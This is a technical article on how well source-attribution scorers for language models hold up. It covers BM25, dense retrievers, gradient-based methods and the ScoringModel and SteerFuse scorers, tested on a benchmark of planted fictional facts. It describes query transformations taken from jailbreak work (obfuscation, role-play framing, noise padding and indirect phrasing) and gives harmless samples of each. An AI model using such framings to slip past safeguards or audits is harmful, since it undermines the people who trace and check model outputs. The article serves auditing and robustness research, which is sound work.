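# How Well Retrieval and Attribution Scorers Withstand Obfuscated, Role-Played, Noisy and Indirect Queries

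## What the scorers do and how the queries are changed

Source attribution for language models is the task of finding the documents behind a model's response. Typically, an auditor has a response that looks false or copied, has the corpus from which the model may have learned it, and wants a short list of documents to read. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) call this task pinpoint provenance in *DataDignity*, and mention copyright audits, misinformation forensics and safety debugging as uses. Because a corpus can hold millions of documents, a program first ranks them with a scorer, a function that gives each candidate document a number for how likely it is to be the source. The auditor then reads from the top of the list.

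A scorer that works on plainly worded questions may fail when the prompt is full of typos or hides the question in a story. How badly it fails depends partly on what it is meant to find.

### Support and influence

The "source" of a response can mean two things, which Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. Support attribution (their "corroborative" attribution) finds documents that contain the information a response expresses. Influence attribution (their "contributive" attribution) estimates which training examples changed the model so that it gave the response.

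Worledge and colleagues use the example question "What is the diameter of the moon?", to which a model answers 3,475 kilometers. An astronomy page with that figure supports the answer, whichever model gave it and whether or not that model trained on the page. Measuring the page's influence requires comparing the model with a second one trained on the same data minus the page. If the second model assigns the answer the same probability, the page had no influence. Worledge and colleagues also propose comparing the two models' answers. The page would then count as influential if the second model answered "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it answered "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance in other units.

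The two relations often pick out different documents. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages and traced about 5,400 facts back to them. BM25, a word-matching method, put a passage that states the fact among its first ten results for 84.5% of the facts. Their own gradient-based method, TrackStar, managed 51.5%. Then they trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average and BM25's by only 0.83%. (One extra step at the end of training is a stand-in for removing the passage from the start, which would mean training the whole model again.)

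TrackStar sometimes ranked a passage about a different subject first. Its top result for the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Its top result for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died was the biography of a professor with the same first name. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model's answers were guesses based on associations, such as those between names and nationalities. A passage can strengthen such a guess without containing the fact.

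In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a small model trained on Wikipedia. Among the ten sentences with the highest influence scores for a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France", 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. The gap between influential and supporting passages may be narrower in larger models, since Chang and colleagues saw it shrink as models grew and trained for longer, although it remained at 8 billion parameters.

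Li and colleagues define their task as finding documents that support a response. They warn that a high rank is evidence of this support, not a definitive claim that the document caused the response.

### The families of scorer

The simplest scorers measure word overlap. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, giving more weight to words that few other documents contain, so an unusual surname counts more than "lighthouse". MinHash compares short runs of adjacent words, using compact signatures to estimate what fraction of all the distinct runs in two texts appear in both. This works well for finding near-duplicates, but a five-word answer has very few runs to share with a 500-word article, so MinHash is less informative when the response is short.

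A dense retriever is a model that turns texts into vectors and ranks documents by the similarity of their vectors to the query's. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models*, contrast this with word matching: the dimensions of such a vector do not stand for particular words, so a document can score well without repeating the query's vocabulary. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

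$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Suppose a query is at (3, 4), document A is at (6, 8) and document B is at (4, 3). A points in the same direction as the query, so its cosine with the query is 1, while B's is 0.96. If a rewording moves the query to (4, 3), B's cosine becomes 1 and A's becomes 0.96, so B now ranks first. The ranking can flip in the same way with real vectors, which have hundreds of dimensions.

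Gradient-based scorers need access to the model itself. The loss measures how improbable the model finds a text, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move the model's parameters to raise that loss fastest. When a training document and a response have gradients that point the same way, a training step on the document also makes the response more probable. Influence functions add a correction for the curvature of the loss. For a training document z and a query-and-response pair z′, Sindlinger and colleagues write the score as

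$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where L is the loss and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives. A positive value means that the loss on the response would rise if the document had been absent from training. Nobody can invert H for a large language model, so every practical method approximates it, and the crudest drops it and compares the bare gradients. Scaling the gradients to equal length turns out to matter a great deal. In Chang and colleagues' web-passage experiment, raw dot products put a passage stating the fact in the first ten for 1.5% of queries and cosines did so for 39.3%, largely because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients.

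Another family of scorers compares hidden states, the model's internal activations as it processes a text. A scorer may take the last layer's activation at the final token, or average over all the tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that cuts an output into chunks, averages the hidden states in each chunk and looks for the training chunks with the most similar representations. Its developers present this as approximate retrieval by meaning and say they do not estimate the effect of removing a training example, so a method can use the model's internals without measuring influence.

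Trained rankers, or learned scorers, are fitted to labelled examples, and the labels determine what they find. Li and colleagues trained theirs to score support by ranking documents that contain the answer above documents that do not. The documents without the answer included anti-documents, which are near-copies of a source with the facts needed for the answer removed or changed. Given the right labels, a scorer that only compares text vectors can also be trained to estimate influence. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 different subsets of training data, recorded each resulting model's loss on test examples, and trained a text-embedding model to reproduce the order of the subsets by loss. The agreement between predicted and measured effects, on a scale with a maximum of 100,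 rose from 7.65 for the original embedding model to 26.23 for the finished scorer. The best gradient method in the comparison reached 18.45.

Evidence about one family of scorers is a poor guide to another. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve scorers based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings and word overlap. They measured how accurately one scorer's scores predict which of two documents another scorer will rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between scorers of the same family. Across families, only the pairings of word overlap with text embeddings exceeded 65%. They varied the models and tasks but not the wording of queries, so their result does not measure robustness. Still, scorers that disagree this much on unaltered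 inputs may not share a weakness to typing errors or role-play.

### Recall@k

Most of the experiments report Recall@k, the share of queries for which a correct source is among the first k documents returned. For example, if the highest-ranked correct source for each of five questions is at rank 1, 4, 9, 30 and 212, Recall@1 is 20%, Recall@5 is 40% and Recall@10 is 60%. If rewording the questions changes those ranks to 3, 12, 15, 41 and 180, Recall@10 falls to 20%, a loss of 40 points, or two thirds of the clean score. Later sections call this fraction the drop rate. The fall from rank 30 to 41 doesn't affect Recall@10, because an auditor who reads ten documents would miss that source either way.

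The name also has an older meaning. Zhao and colleagues point out that traditional retrieval benchmarks measure the fraction of all relevant documents that the system found. If four documents state a fact and one of them appears in the first ten results, the query scores 25% on the traditional measure and 100% on the version used here. Li and colleagues use the more lenient version and count any rewritten copy of the source article that preserves the answer as a hit.

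### One question in seven wordings

The table shows one question about Port Ellory, a fictional place, in the forms the experiments use. The first row is the clean query, and the others are transformed queries, which change the wording or framing but keep the intended answer.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Clean | Which glassmaker made the lens for the Port Ellory lighthouse? |
| Paraphrased | Who was the craftsman behind the glass in Port Ellory's lighthouse lamp? |
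| Misspelled | Wich glasmaker made the lens for the Port Elory lighthouse? |
| Obfuscated | Which gardener folded the spoon for the Port Ellory orchard? (gardener = glassmaker, folded = made, spoon = lens, orchard = lighthouse) |
| Role-played | Field notes from a maritime historian. Main query: which glassmaker made the lens for the Port Ellory lighthouse? |
| Padded with noise | The afternoon had misplaced its umbrella again, and nobody at the station minded. By the way, which glassmaker made the lens for the Port Ellory lighthouse? |
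| Indirect | Each evening the keeper at Port Ellory polishes the great lens and wonders whose furnace it came from. What name would settle the matter? |

The last four rows follow the templates of Li and colleagues. Their obfuscation replaces at least half of the main nouns, verbs and adjectives with unrelated words and records a mapping back to the originals. The role-play frames use a fixed list of speakers, such as a historian, a journalist or a policy maker. The noise comes from a bank of sentences with no particular topic. For the indirect form, a language model rewrites the question in a randomly chosen style, such as legal analysis or satire, and may turn it into a riddle or a short dialogue.

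Role-play and padding add words around the question but leave it intact. A typing error can remove BM25's most useful match, since "Elory" no longer matches "Ellory". Obfuscation replaces clues with words that point to the wrong documents, so an article on orchards now shares a word with the query. The indirect form drops "glassmaker" and "lighthouse", and it may also make the question ambiguous. A reader could reasonably answer the example above with the name of a person, a workshop or a town. Li and colleagues say that the underlying question is intended to stay the same, but a rewrite may still alter it, and a lower score would then not be purely a failure of the scorer.

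Obfuscation, role-play, padding and indirect questions come from work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce output that its developer trained it to refuse. Li and colleagues apply these forms to harmless questions about invented topics and describe them as controlled stress tests, not as a full list of what people do. Auditors have reason to care about these forms because someone else writes the prompt, and a prompt that led to disputed output is probably stranger than most. Ordinary users also give models personas and paste in long irrelevant preambles without trying to bypass safeguards.

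### Two routes from the prompt to the score

Li and colleagues write the response to a transformed query as

$$r = M(J(q))$$

where q is the original question, J the transformation and M the model. A scorer may take in the question, the response or both, so a changed prompt can affect its ranking by two routes.

One route is the query text. If the scorer takes the padded version of the Port Ellory question as input, it matches the sentence about the umbrella against the corpus along with the rest, even if the model ignored that sentence and gave the same answer as before. The other route is the response. The model might answer the plain question with just a name. If a maritime historian asks, it might write a paragraph of period detail that includes the name. If the question is put indirectly, through the keeper and the furnace, it might reflect on craftsmanship and never give the name, which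 leaves even a good scorer that works from the response with nothing to find.

Changed wording can affect a scorer through the query, the model's response, or both, depending on the set-up. Answer-only scoring ranks documents from the response alone, so any loss must come through the response. Question-and-answer scoring uses both texts, so a loss can come through either, unless the auditor knows the plain question and supplies it in place of the prompt. It is therefore worth checking in each experiment whether the scorer received q or J(q). An ordinary search engine has no model response to read, so changed wording can affect it only through the query.

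Gradient-based scorers are harder to classify as answer-only or prompt-dependent. TrackStar computes the loss over the response tokens only, but the model predicts those tokens with the prompt as context, so a different prompt gives a different gradient even when the response is identical.

This also affects what counts as an error. Under Worledge and colleagues' definition of support, the documents that support a claim stay the same however the user phrases the request, so if the response makes the same claim and the ranking gets worse, the scorer has made an error. Their loss-based definition of influence concerns the loss on a response given a particular input. If the question is asked in the role of a historian, training examples that contain historians may have contributed more to the response, so an influence scorer that changes its ranking could be right.

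## An experiment with planted documents: design and scoring methods

To measure how much accuracy a scorer loses when the wording changes, you have to know the correct source of each answer. That is nearly impossible with real text, because a model may have learned a fact like the diameter of the moon from any of thousands of pages, and nobody can list them all. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They further trained nine language models on FakeWiki, their benchmark of articles about things that do not exist. If one of those models correctly names the glassmaker of an imaginary lighthouse, it almost certainly learned the name from the planted text.

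### The articles and their variants

Li and colleagues had three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4) write the articles. They told the models to invent a realistic-sounding topic and describe it in at most 500 words of encyclopedic prose, with consistent made-up details. The topics covered people, places, artifacts, events, organizations and technical concepts. They removed near-duplicates with MinHash, discarding articles whose estimated overlap in word sequences exceeded 85%. They then had a language model judge from each title alone whether the topic exists, and dropped the articles whose topics it judged to be real, which left 3,537 articles.

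A language model wrote five questions of at most 20 words for each article, with answers of at most five words. Other prompts produced variants of the article. The table illustrates these variants for the Port Ellory lighthouse, assuming the answer is "Thomas Wren".

| Text | Sentence bearing on the answer | Correct source? |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | Thomas Wren, a glassmaker from Hale, made the lighthouse's lens in 1871. | Yes |
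| Paraphrase | The lens, which dates from 1871, was the work of the Hale glassmaker Thomas Wren. | Yes |
| Camouflaged rewrite | (in an article about bread) The baker's mark was a small brown songbird, which he had named after the doubting apostle. | Yes |
| Anti-document | A glassmaker from Hale made the lighthouse's lens in 1871. | No |

The camouflaged rewrites, which Li and colleagues call retro-generated documents, are the strangest of these. The model that wrote them received only the questions and answers. It had to choose an unrelated topic and hide the meaning of each answer exactly once, using a synonym or a mild pun in an inconspicuous place such as a footnote or a picture caption, so that a keyword search would not find it. The instructions forbade any mention of the question, so a rewrite may contain the answer without the fact that connects it to the question. For example, the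 sentence about the baker gives a reader no reason to think that anyone called Wren made a lens. It's doubtful that such a text supports the response in the sense of support attribution.

This probably does little harm at test time, since the original or a paraphrase is enough for a hit. It matters more during training, because the learned scorer treats the article about bread as a correct source too.

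To make anti-documents, by contrast, a language model removed the answers to all five questions from each article, editing as lightly as possible and keeping the topic's name and most of the wording. The anti-documents stay in the candidate pool but never count as correct. A scorer that detects only topic and style will rank an article and its anti-document about equally. However, Recall@10 penalizes this mistake only lightly, because an anti-document in first place does not lower the score if the true source comes second.

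### Planting the articles in nine models

The models range from 1.1 to 8 billion parameters: TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3.2 (1B and 3B), Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues started from the public chat versions and continued pretraining them on FakeWiki with next-token prediction, making three passes over the text. The training text included the variants but not the questions, reference answers or transformed queries. Li and colleagues list anti-documents among the variants, so the models apparently trained on some altered facts as well as the original ones.

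Each model then answered the questions, once in their clean form and once under each transformation. Li and colleagues trained their learned scorer on the responses about 80% of the articles and tested it on the responses about the other 20%, which leaves roughly 700 articles and 3,500 questions for testing under each condition. The split applies only to the scorer, because the language models had trained on all the articles. A scorer still had to search the full corpus.

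Li and colleagues label the article from which a question came as the correct source of the response, whatever the model answered. If the model names the wrong glassmaker, the lighthouse article still counts as the source, although it doesn't support that response. When recall falls under a transformation, part of the fall may therefore come from worse answers. Li and colleagues do not report how often the models answered correctly, and the size of that part can't be determined from their design.

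### The four transformations as applied

To make each role-play query, a program drew a role and one of several short frames, such as an internal memo, a draft dialogue or field notes, and put the question inside the frame. The role belongs to the person asking, and the model is not told to answer in character. A long persona prompt, like those users give chatbots, might affect the response much more.

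In the noise condition, the template puts all the filler text first, followed by "By the way" and the question, although Li and colleagues write that the filler "surrounds" the question. The experiment therefore does not test filler after the question or on both sides of it.

Li and colleagues also describe obfuscation inconsistently, in one place calling it synonym substitution. A synonym would turn "glassmaker" into "glass artisan", which a dense retriever should handle fairly well. The template instead requires unrelated words, like the gardener and spoon in the earlier example, and does not require a fluent sentence. Li and colleagues do not state whether the target model received the mapping back to the original words. With the mapping, the model can decode the question, and a scorer given the whole prompt also receives the original words. Without it, the model can do little more than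 guess from any names left unchanged.

Li and colleagues describe the questions in the indirect condition as "indirect or multi-hop". A multi-hop question requires chaining several facts together, but the template's only instruction is to convey the question subtly, so the condition mostly tests how well the scorers handle vague questions.

### ScoringModel, the learned scorer

Li and colleagues trained one scorer per language model and called the design ScoringModel. It starts from a list of numbers, x, for the response and another for the document. They tried three kinds of input:

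- hidden states from the language model's last layer, averaged over the tokens;
- text embeddings from MiniLM, a small dense retriever, computed on the question-and-answer pair for the response side and on the article for the document side;
- both lists joined end to end.

They picked one kind for each language model by its recall on clean validation questions.

The same small network processes both sides:

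$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{Dropout}(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x))$$

The matrix W₁ turns the input into 2,048 numbers, and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero. Dropout switches off a random tenth of them during training, so that the network doesn't rely on any single one. W₂ reduces the result to 512 numbers. The score of document D for response r is the cosine of the two outputs divided by a constant τ, the temperature, which Li and colleagues set to 0.05:

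$$s(r,D) = \frac{\cos\big(f(x_r),\,f(x_D)\big)}{\tau}$$

Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to minimize a loss called InfoNCE. For a response r with correct source D⁺ and a set N of wrong documents, or negatives, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(r,D^+)}}{e^{s(r,D^+)} + \sum_{D \in N} e^{s(r,D)}}$$

The fraction can be read as the probability that the scorer assigns to the correct document in a multiple-choice test, and the loss is small when that probability is near 1. Take one response with its source article and two negatives:

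| Document | Cosine | Score | e^score, relative to the source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source article | 0.80 | 16 | 1 | 73.1% |
| Its anti-document | 0.75 | 15 | 0.368 | 26.9% |
| Unrelated article | 0.30 | 6 | 0.00005 | 0.003% |

The loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.313. If training lowers the anti-document's cosine to 0.60, the source's share rises to 98.2% and the loss drops to 0.018. Lowering the unrelated article's cosine would change almost nothing, because the low temperature already makes its share negligible. With τ = 1, the three shares would be 39%, 37% and 24%, and much of the training would go toward pushing away a document that the scorer already ranks far below the others.

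So the choice of negatives largely determines what the scorer learns. Li and colleagues used three kinds. In-batch negatives are the sources of the other responses in the same training batch of 128. They take no extra work to collect and are mostly easy. Harder negatives are articles close in topic or meaning, retrieved by an embedding model, and the hardest are the anti-documents.

This differs somewhat from how the loss was first used. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced InfoNCE with randomly sampled negatives. With such negatives, the best possible scorer estimates how much more probable an item is in the given context than in general. When the negatives are chosen for their difficulty, the score no longer has that interpretation, though it can still rank documents.

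The anti-documents may also offer a shortcut. The same prompt produced all of them, for both training and testing, and they are wrong for every question. The network could learn to recognize edited articles, for instance by their vagueness where an encyclopedia would give a name, and score them lower without comparing them to the response. Off-the-shelf retrievers have had no chance to learn this, so it could explain some of ScoringModel's advantage. Testing with anti-documents written by people or generated from a different prompt would help show whether it does.

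Li and colleagues trained ScoringModel only on responses to clean questions, for up to eight passes over the data, and kept the version with the best recall on clean validation questions. The transformed queries therefore tested it on both new articles and new prompt styles.

### SteerFuse, the scorer without training

The second method, SteerFuse, has no learned parameters of its own. It assumes that a document containing the answer should push the model's internal state towards that answer. Li and colleagues begin with an exact test of this that takes a lot of compute, then replace it in stages with one that takes little.

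The exact test uses activation patching, in which an experimenter overwrites part of a model's internal state and observes how the output changes. First the model processes document D, and the average of its hidden states in a chosen layer becomes the document's vector, v_D. Next, take a response with tokens y₁ to y_m, and let h_i be the hidden state from which the model predicts token y_i. The patch mixes in a fraction α of the document's vector:

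$$\tilde{h}_i = (1-\alpha)\,h_i + \alpha\, v_D$$

The score is the total gain in the log-probability of the response:

$$\Delta(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[\log p(y_i;\tilde{h}_i) - \log p(y_i;h_i)\right]$$

A large positive value means the document makes the model more confident in the response it gave. Calculating this value directly takes one patched run of the model per document in the corpus, for each response. The value also measures support more than influence, because a document could raise the probability of the response even if the model had never trained on it.

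**The first-order expansion.** For a small α, a straight line approximates the gain well. Write g_i for the gradient of the log-probability of y_i with respect to the hidden state h_i. Then

$$\Delta(D) \approx \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} g_i^{\top}(v_D - h_i)$$

The part containing h_i is the same for every document, so dropping it does not change the ranking. The remaining score is the dot product of v_D with g, the sum of the g_i. The document vectors can be stored, and each new response needs only one backward pass to compute g.

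The expansion ignores curvature, meaning the change in the gradient along the way from the old state to the patched one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied this kind of approximation as a tool for finding which parts of a network cause its behavior. For a patch that shifts the state by δ, they write the error as

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

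where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the state. They traced most of the error to nonlinear operations in the layers after the patch. SteerFuse patches the final layer, so it escapes most of this. In Li and colleagues' derivation only the output matrix and the softmax, the function that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities, come afterwards. The log-probability is a concave function of the last hidden state, so the straight line can overstate the gain from a document but never understate it.

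Because the patching happens so late, no attention layer processes the document's vector together with the question, and the test cannot show whether the model would have used the document to answer it.

**The output-matrix shortcut.** The output matrix W has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of a row with the last hidden state is that token's logit, the raw score before the softmax. At the final layer the gradient therefore has a simple form:

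$$g_i = W_{y_i} - \sum_{w} p(w)\,W_w$$

This is the row for the token the model produced, minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. Li and colleagues drop the average and replace g with the sum of the rows W_{y_i}, which avoids the backward pass and a multiplication over the whole vocabulary.

They caution that the missing term can matter when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A little algebra suggests that it also matters when the model is confident. If p_i is the probability of the produced token and W̄_i the weighted average row of all the *other* tokens, the gradient equals

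$$g_i = (1-p_i)\,(W_{y_i} - \overline{W}_i)$$

The shortcut drops two things. The first is the factor 1 − p_i. In the exact gradient, a token with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01 and a token with probability 0.3 gets 0.7, whereas the shortcut gives both full weight. Dropping the factor may do no harm. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the same factor in gradient-based scorers on another benchmark of planted facts. They found that it suppresses the tokens that state the fact when the model predicts them confidently, and that removing it improved rankings.

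Dropping W̄_i is harder to defend, because this term separates the answer from its competitors. Suppose the model gives "Wren" a probability of 0.6 and "Webb" 0.4, and their rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first number is common to surnames, and the second distinguishes these two. The average row is (1, 0.2), so the exact gradient for "Wren" is (1, 1) − (1, 0.2) = (0, 0.8), and the common part cancels. The shortcut skips the subtraction and uses (1, 1). Suppose also that a document full of surnames has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a document specifically about Wren has (0, 1). Their dot products with the exact gradient are 0.48 and 0.80, which ranks the document about Wren first. Their cosines with the shortcut's vector are 0.99 and 0.71, which ranks it second.

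**What the score measures in the end.** The implemented activation score is the cosine

$$s_{\text{act}}(r,D) = \cos\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} W_{y_i},\; v_D\Big)$$

The cosine also discards the length of the document's vector. For long articles, Li and colleagues split the text into chunks of whole sentences, scored each chunk, and kept the highest score.

The response side of this formula now depends only on which tokens the response contains, not on their order or the model's state while answering, so a changed prompt can affect it only by changing those tokens. On the document side, v_D is an average of hidden states, so its dot product with a row W_y is the average logit of token y over the positions in the document. Apart from the scaling, a document scores highly if the model, while processing it, gives the answer's tokens high next-token logits on average. This is closer to soft word matching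 than to the intervention with which the derivation began.

**Fusion with a text retriever.** Because the activation score is noisy, SteerFuse combines it with the cosine similarity from MiniLM, computed on the question and answer together. The two scores have different scales, so Li and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. *Know When to Fuse* (2024), a study of non-English legal search, defines both. Z-score fusion subtracts the mean of the candidates' scores for the query, divides by their standard deviation, and then takes a weighted average. For example, a text cosine of 0.62 among candidates with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10 becomes 3.2. An activation cosine of 0.07, with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.01, becomes 2.0. With equal weights, the fused score is 2.6. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only the documents' positions. Each ranking adds 1/(k + rank) to a document's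 score, where k is a constant, commonly 60. This method is insensitive to odd score distributions, but it ignores how far the first result is ahead of the second.

Li and colleagues chose SteerFuse's weights and fusion method on validation data separately for each language model and each transformation, but they selected ScoringModel on clean questions alone. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of prompt produced a response could not tune SteerFuse this way, so its results on transformed queries are somewhat optimistic.

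### The baselines and the methods missing from them

Li and colleagues compared their two methods with eleven baselines. Ten of these come from running five methods twice, once on the response alone and once on the question and response. The five methods are MinHash and the dense retrievers MiniLM, MPNet, BGE-base and Contriever. MiniLM and MPNet belong to the Sentence-BERT (SBERT) family of sentence-embedding models. The eleventh baseline ranks documents by the similarity of embeddings from a language model with an output layer fine-tuned on FakeWiki. "Best baseline" in their results means the highest scorer of the eleven for a given language model and query condition. This favors the baselines because the choice is made with hindsight, which nobody would have in practice.

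It is less clear which question the question-and-answer versions received. Li and colleagues write that these scorers had access to the original question, in which case a transformation could hurt them only by changing the response. But the results fit better if they received the transformed question, because under obfuscation the question-and-answer versions often get much worse while the answer-only versions of the same retrievers improve.

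The most surprising omission is BM25. Sindlinger and colleagues call it the standard baseline for tracing facts, and they cite an earlier experiment in which it beat both a gradient method and retrieval by embeddings. Yu and colleagues included it in their benchmark, where the test questions have a different format from the training documents. It performed strongly throughout because the invented functions and rules have distinctive names that link a question to its documents, as do FakeWiki's invented topics. MinHash is a poor substitute because it is weak on short responses. The reported margins might be considerably smaller against BM25, at least for role-play and padding, which leave the names in the question intact.

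Li and colleagues also ran no gradient-based scorers, arguing that these address a complementary question about training. They could have included them, since the nine FakeWiki models are small and have a known training set, and Chang and colleagues had already compared BM25, a text-embedding model and two gradient methods on the same facts. The experiment does not test whether gradient-based rankings hold when the wording changes.

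The dense retrievers are a generation old. More recent embedding models build on large language models. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), for example, describes a series with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. These models accept instructions along with the text, so an auditor could ask for a document that contains the answer, not just one on the same topic. They might also cope better with a riddle or a role-play frame, but this comparison doesn't show whether they do.

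Finally, the text retrievers may have had an avoidable disadvantage. By default, MiniLM cuts off any text after 256 word pieces, roughly 200 English words, according to documentation quoted by luciancap001 in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, a discussion on the model's download page. A maintainer of the software replied that longer inputs had given worse results in tests. FakeWiki articles run to 500 words, and Li and colleagues mention splitting documents into chunks only for the activation score. If they kept the default elsewhere, MiniLM never processed facts in the second half of a long article. The same limit would then apply to SteerFuse's text component and to ScoringModel wherever it takes MiniLM embeddings as input.

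## What the planted-document experiment found

Indirect queries lowered scores by far the most, followed by obfuscation, noise and role-play. With ScoringModel, the trained scorer of Li and colleagues, indirect queries reduced the share of questions with a correct source among the first ten results from 77.2% to 17.7%. The table shows Recall@10 averaged over the nine language models, with the points lost from the clean score in parentheses.

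| Query | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Role-played | 42.9 (−12.8) | 50.1 (−19.1) | 62.5 (−14.7) |
| Padded with noise | 36.7 (−19.0) | 47.0 (−22.2) | 59.2 (−18.0) |
| Obfuscated | 39.1 (−16.6) | 30.5 (−38.7) | 44.4 (−32.8) |
| Indirect | 12.0 (−43.7) | 14.5 (−54.7) | 17.7 (−59.5) |

ScoringModel beat the best baseline in 41 of the 45 combinations of language model and query type. Three of its four losses were on obfuscated queries, all to answer-only MiniLM, a retriever that was not trained on FakeWiki.

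Some of this order is more certain than the rest. ScoringModel scored lowest on indirect questions for all nine models, between 12.7 and 21.8. Obfuscation lowered its score by between 17 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 54 on TinyLlama. Noise did more harm than role-play on average, but on three models the two scores were within about a point of each other. Li and colleagues trained each scorer three times with different random seeds, and the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.94 points, so a one-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

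### One retriever at a time

In the "best baseline" column, obfuscation looks milder than noise. This is misleading, because the best baseline is a different method in different rows. On clean questions, a retriever that received both the question and the answer came first on all nine models. Under obfuscation, an answer-only retriever did. An auditor who had settled on one retriever beforehand would have seen something quite different, as the averages for individual retrievers show:

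| Retriever | Clean | Role-played | Noise | Obfuscated | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (QA) | 54.0 | 37.2 | 35.6 | 12.9 | 10.6 |
| MPNet (QA) | 51.6 | 37.4 | 21.4 | 4.9 | 10.1 |
| BGE-base (QA) | 39.0 | 34.3 | 19.2 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| MiniLM (answer-only) | 18.4 | 17.6 | 24.6 | 38.6 | 9.0 |
| MPNet (answer-only) | 17.0 | 16.0 | 22.5 | 34.7 | 7.9 |
| BGE-base (answer-only) | 14.0 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 28.6 | 6.6 |

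With the question included, obfuscation is nearly as destructive as indirect phrasing for MiniLM and BGE, and it is worse for MPNet. Padding costs MPNet 30 points and MiniLM only 18, although the two retrievers are close relatives and do about equally well on clean questions. BGE loses less than 5 points to role-play. (MinHash never found the source for more than 0.5% of queries of any kind, which is close to what ten random picks would achieve.)

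### Damage through the question and through the response

The answer-only rows show how a changed prompt affects recall through the response alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, obfuscation cut recall for question-and-answer MiniLM from 70.9 to 18.3 but raised it for answer-only MiniLM from 7.3 to 59.2. Both versions used the same responses to the obfuscated questions, so the question text caused the lower recall in the question-and-answer version. On their own, these responses worked much better as retrieval queries than the responses to clean questions.

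Answer-only MiniLM improved under obfuscation on eight of the nine models. Brief answers to plain questions would explain its low clean scores, since a reply like "In 1871" could belong to hundreds of articles. The responses to obfuscated questions must have contained more about the subject, but this doesn't explain why they did.

One possible reason is that the prompt included the mapping from substitutes back to original words. The language model could then have restated the decoded question before answering, for example as "You are asking who made the lens for the Port Ellory lighthouse," and an answer-only retriever would have received the clean question along with the answer. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since answer-only MiniLM reached 60.7 on Llama-3.2-3B under obfuscation, not far below the 64.9 that MiniLM reached with the clean question and its answer.

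This is conjecture, since Li and colleagues include no sample responses. Still, the models are fairly unlikely to have decoded the questions without a mapping. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar on harmless tasks, such as judging whether a product review is positive. The experiment replaced part of the vocabulary with unrelated words and gave the models 20 solved examples. In one version, each word always had the same substitute, so a model could in principle work out the code. In the other, the substitutes changed at random. Llama-3.1-8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly with the fixed code and 64.7% with the random one. A model with 70 billion parameters gained no more from the fixed code than the small one did. If 20 examples help this little, a single question with no examples should be nearly impossible to decode.

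Recall could have risen under obfuscation even if the model did not decode the question. An invented name like "Port Ellory" may often have survived the substitution. A model given a nonsensical question about Port Ellory might write a long paragraph about the place, and the name alone would lead a retriever to the right article, even if the response never included the glassmaker's name. So the rise in recall may reflect topical resemblance, which Li and colleagues wanted their benchmark to separate from support. Reading a few dozen of the responses would probably show which explanation is right.

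TinyLlama's answer-only score instead fell from 57.5 to 18.7. It started far above the other models, perhaps because it repeated the question or wrote at length even when the question was clean, and it may have been too weak to do anything useful with the obfuscated version. On Mistral-7B's responses, the answer-only MiniLM score rose from 15.1 to 22.2, while the answer-only BGE score fell from 25.0 to 16.9.

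Noise had a similar but milder double effect. On Llama-3.2-1B, padding the query raised the answer-only MiniLM score from 24.0 to 57.5 but lowered the question-and-answer score from 69.2 to 53.3. The responses again became better evidence, while the filler in the query made the ranking worse. On average across the models, role-play hardly affected the answer-only scores, so most of its damage to the question-and-answer retrievers probably also came from the query text.

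Indirect questions halved the answer-only MiniLM score, from 18.4 to 9.0, and adding the question raised it only to 10.6. No method exceeded 22% on any of the nine models.

### Whether the models gave the fact

Li and colleagues do not report the models' answer accuracy, so a low score on indirect questions could mean either that the scorers failed or that there was nothing for them to find.

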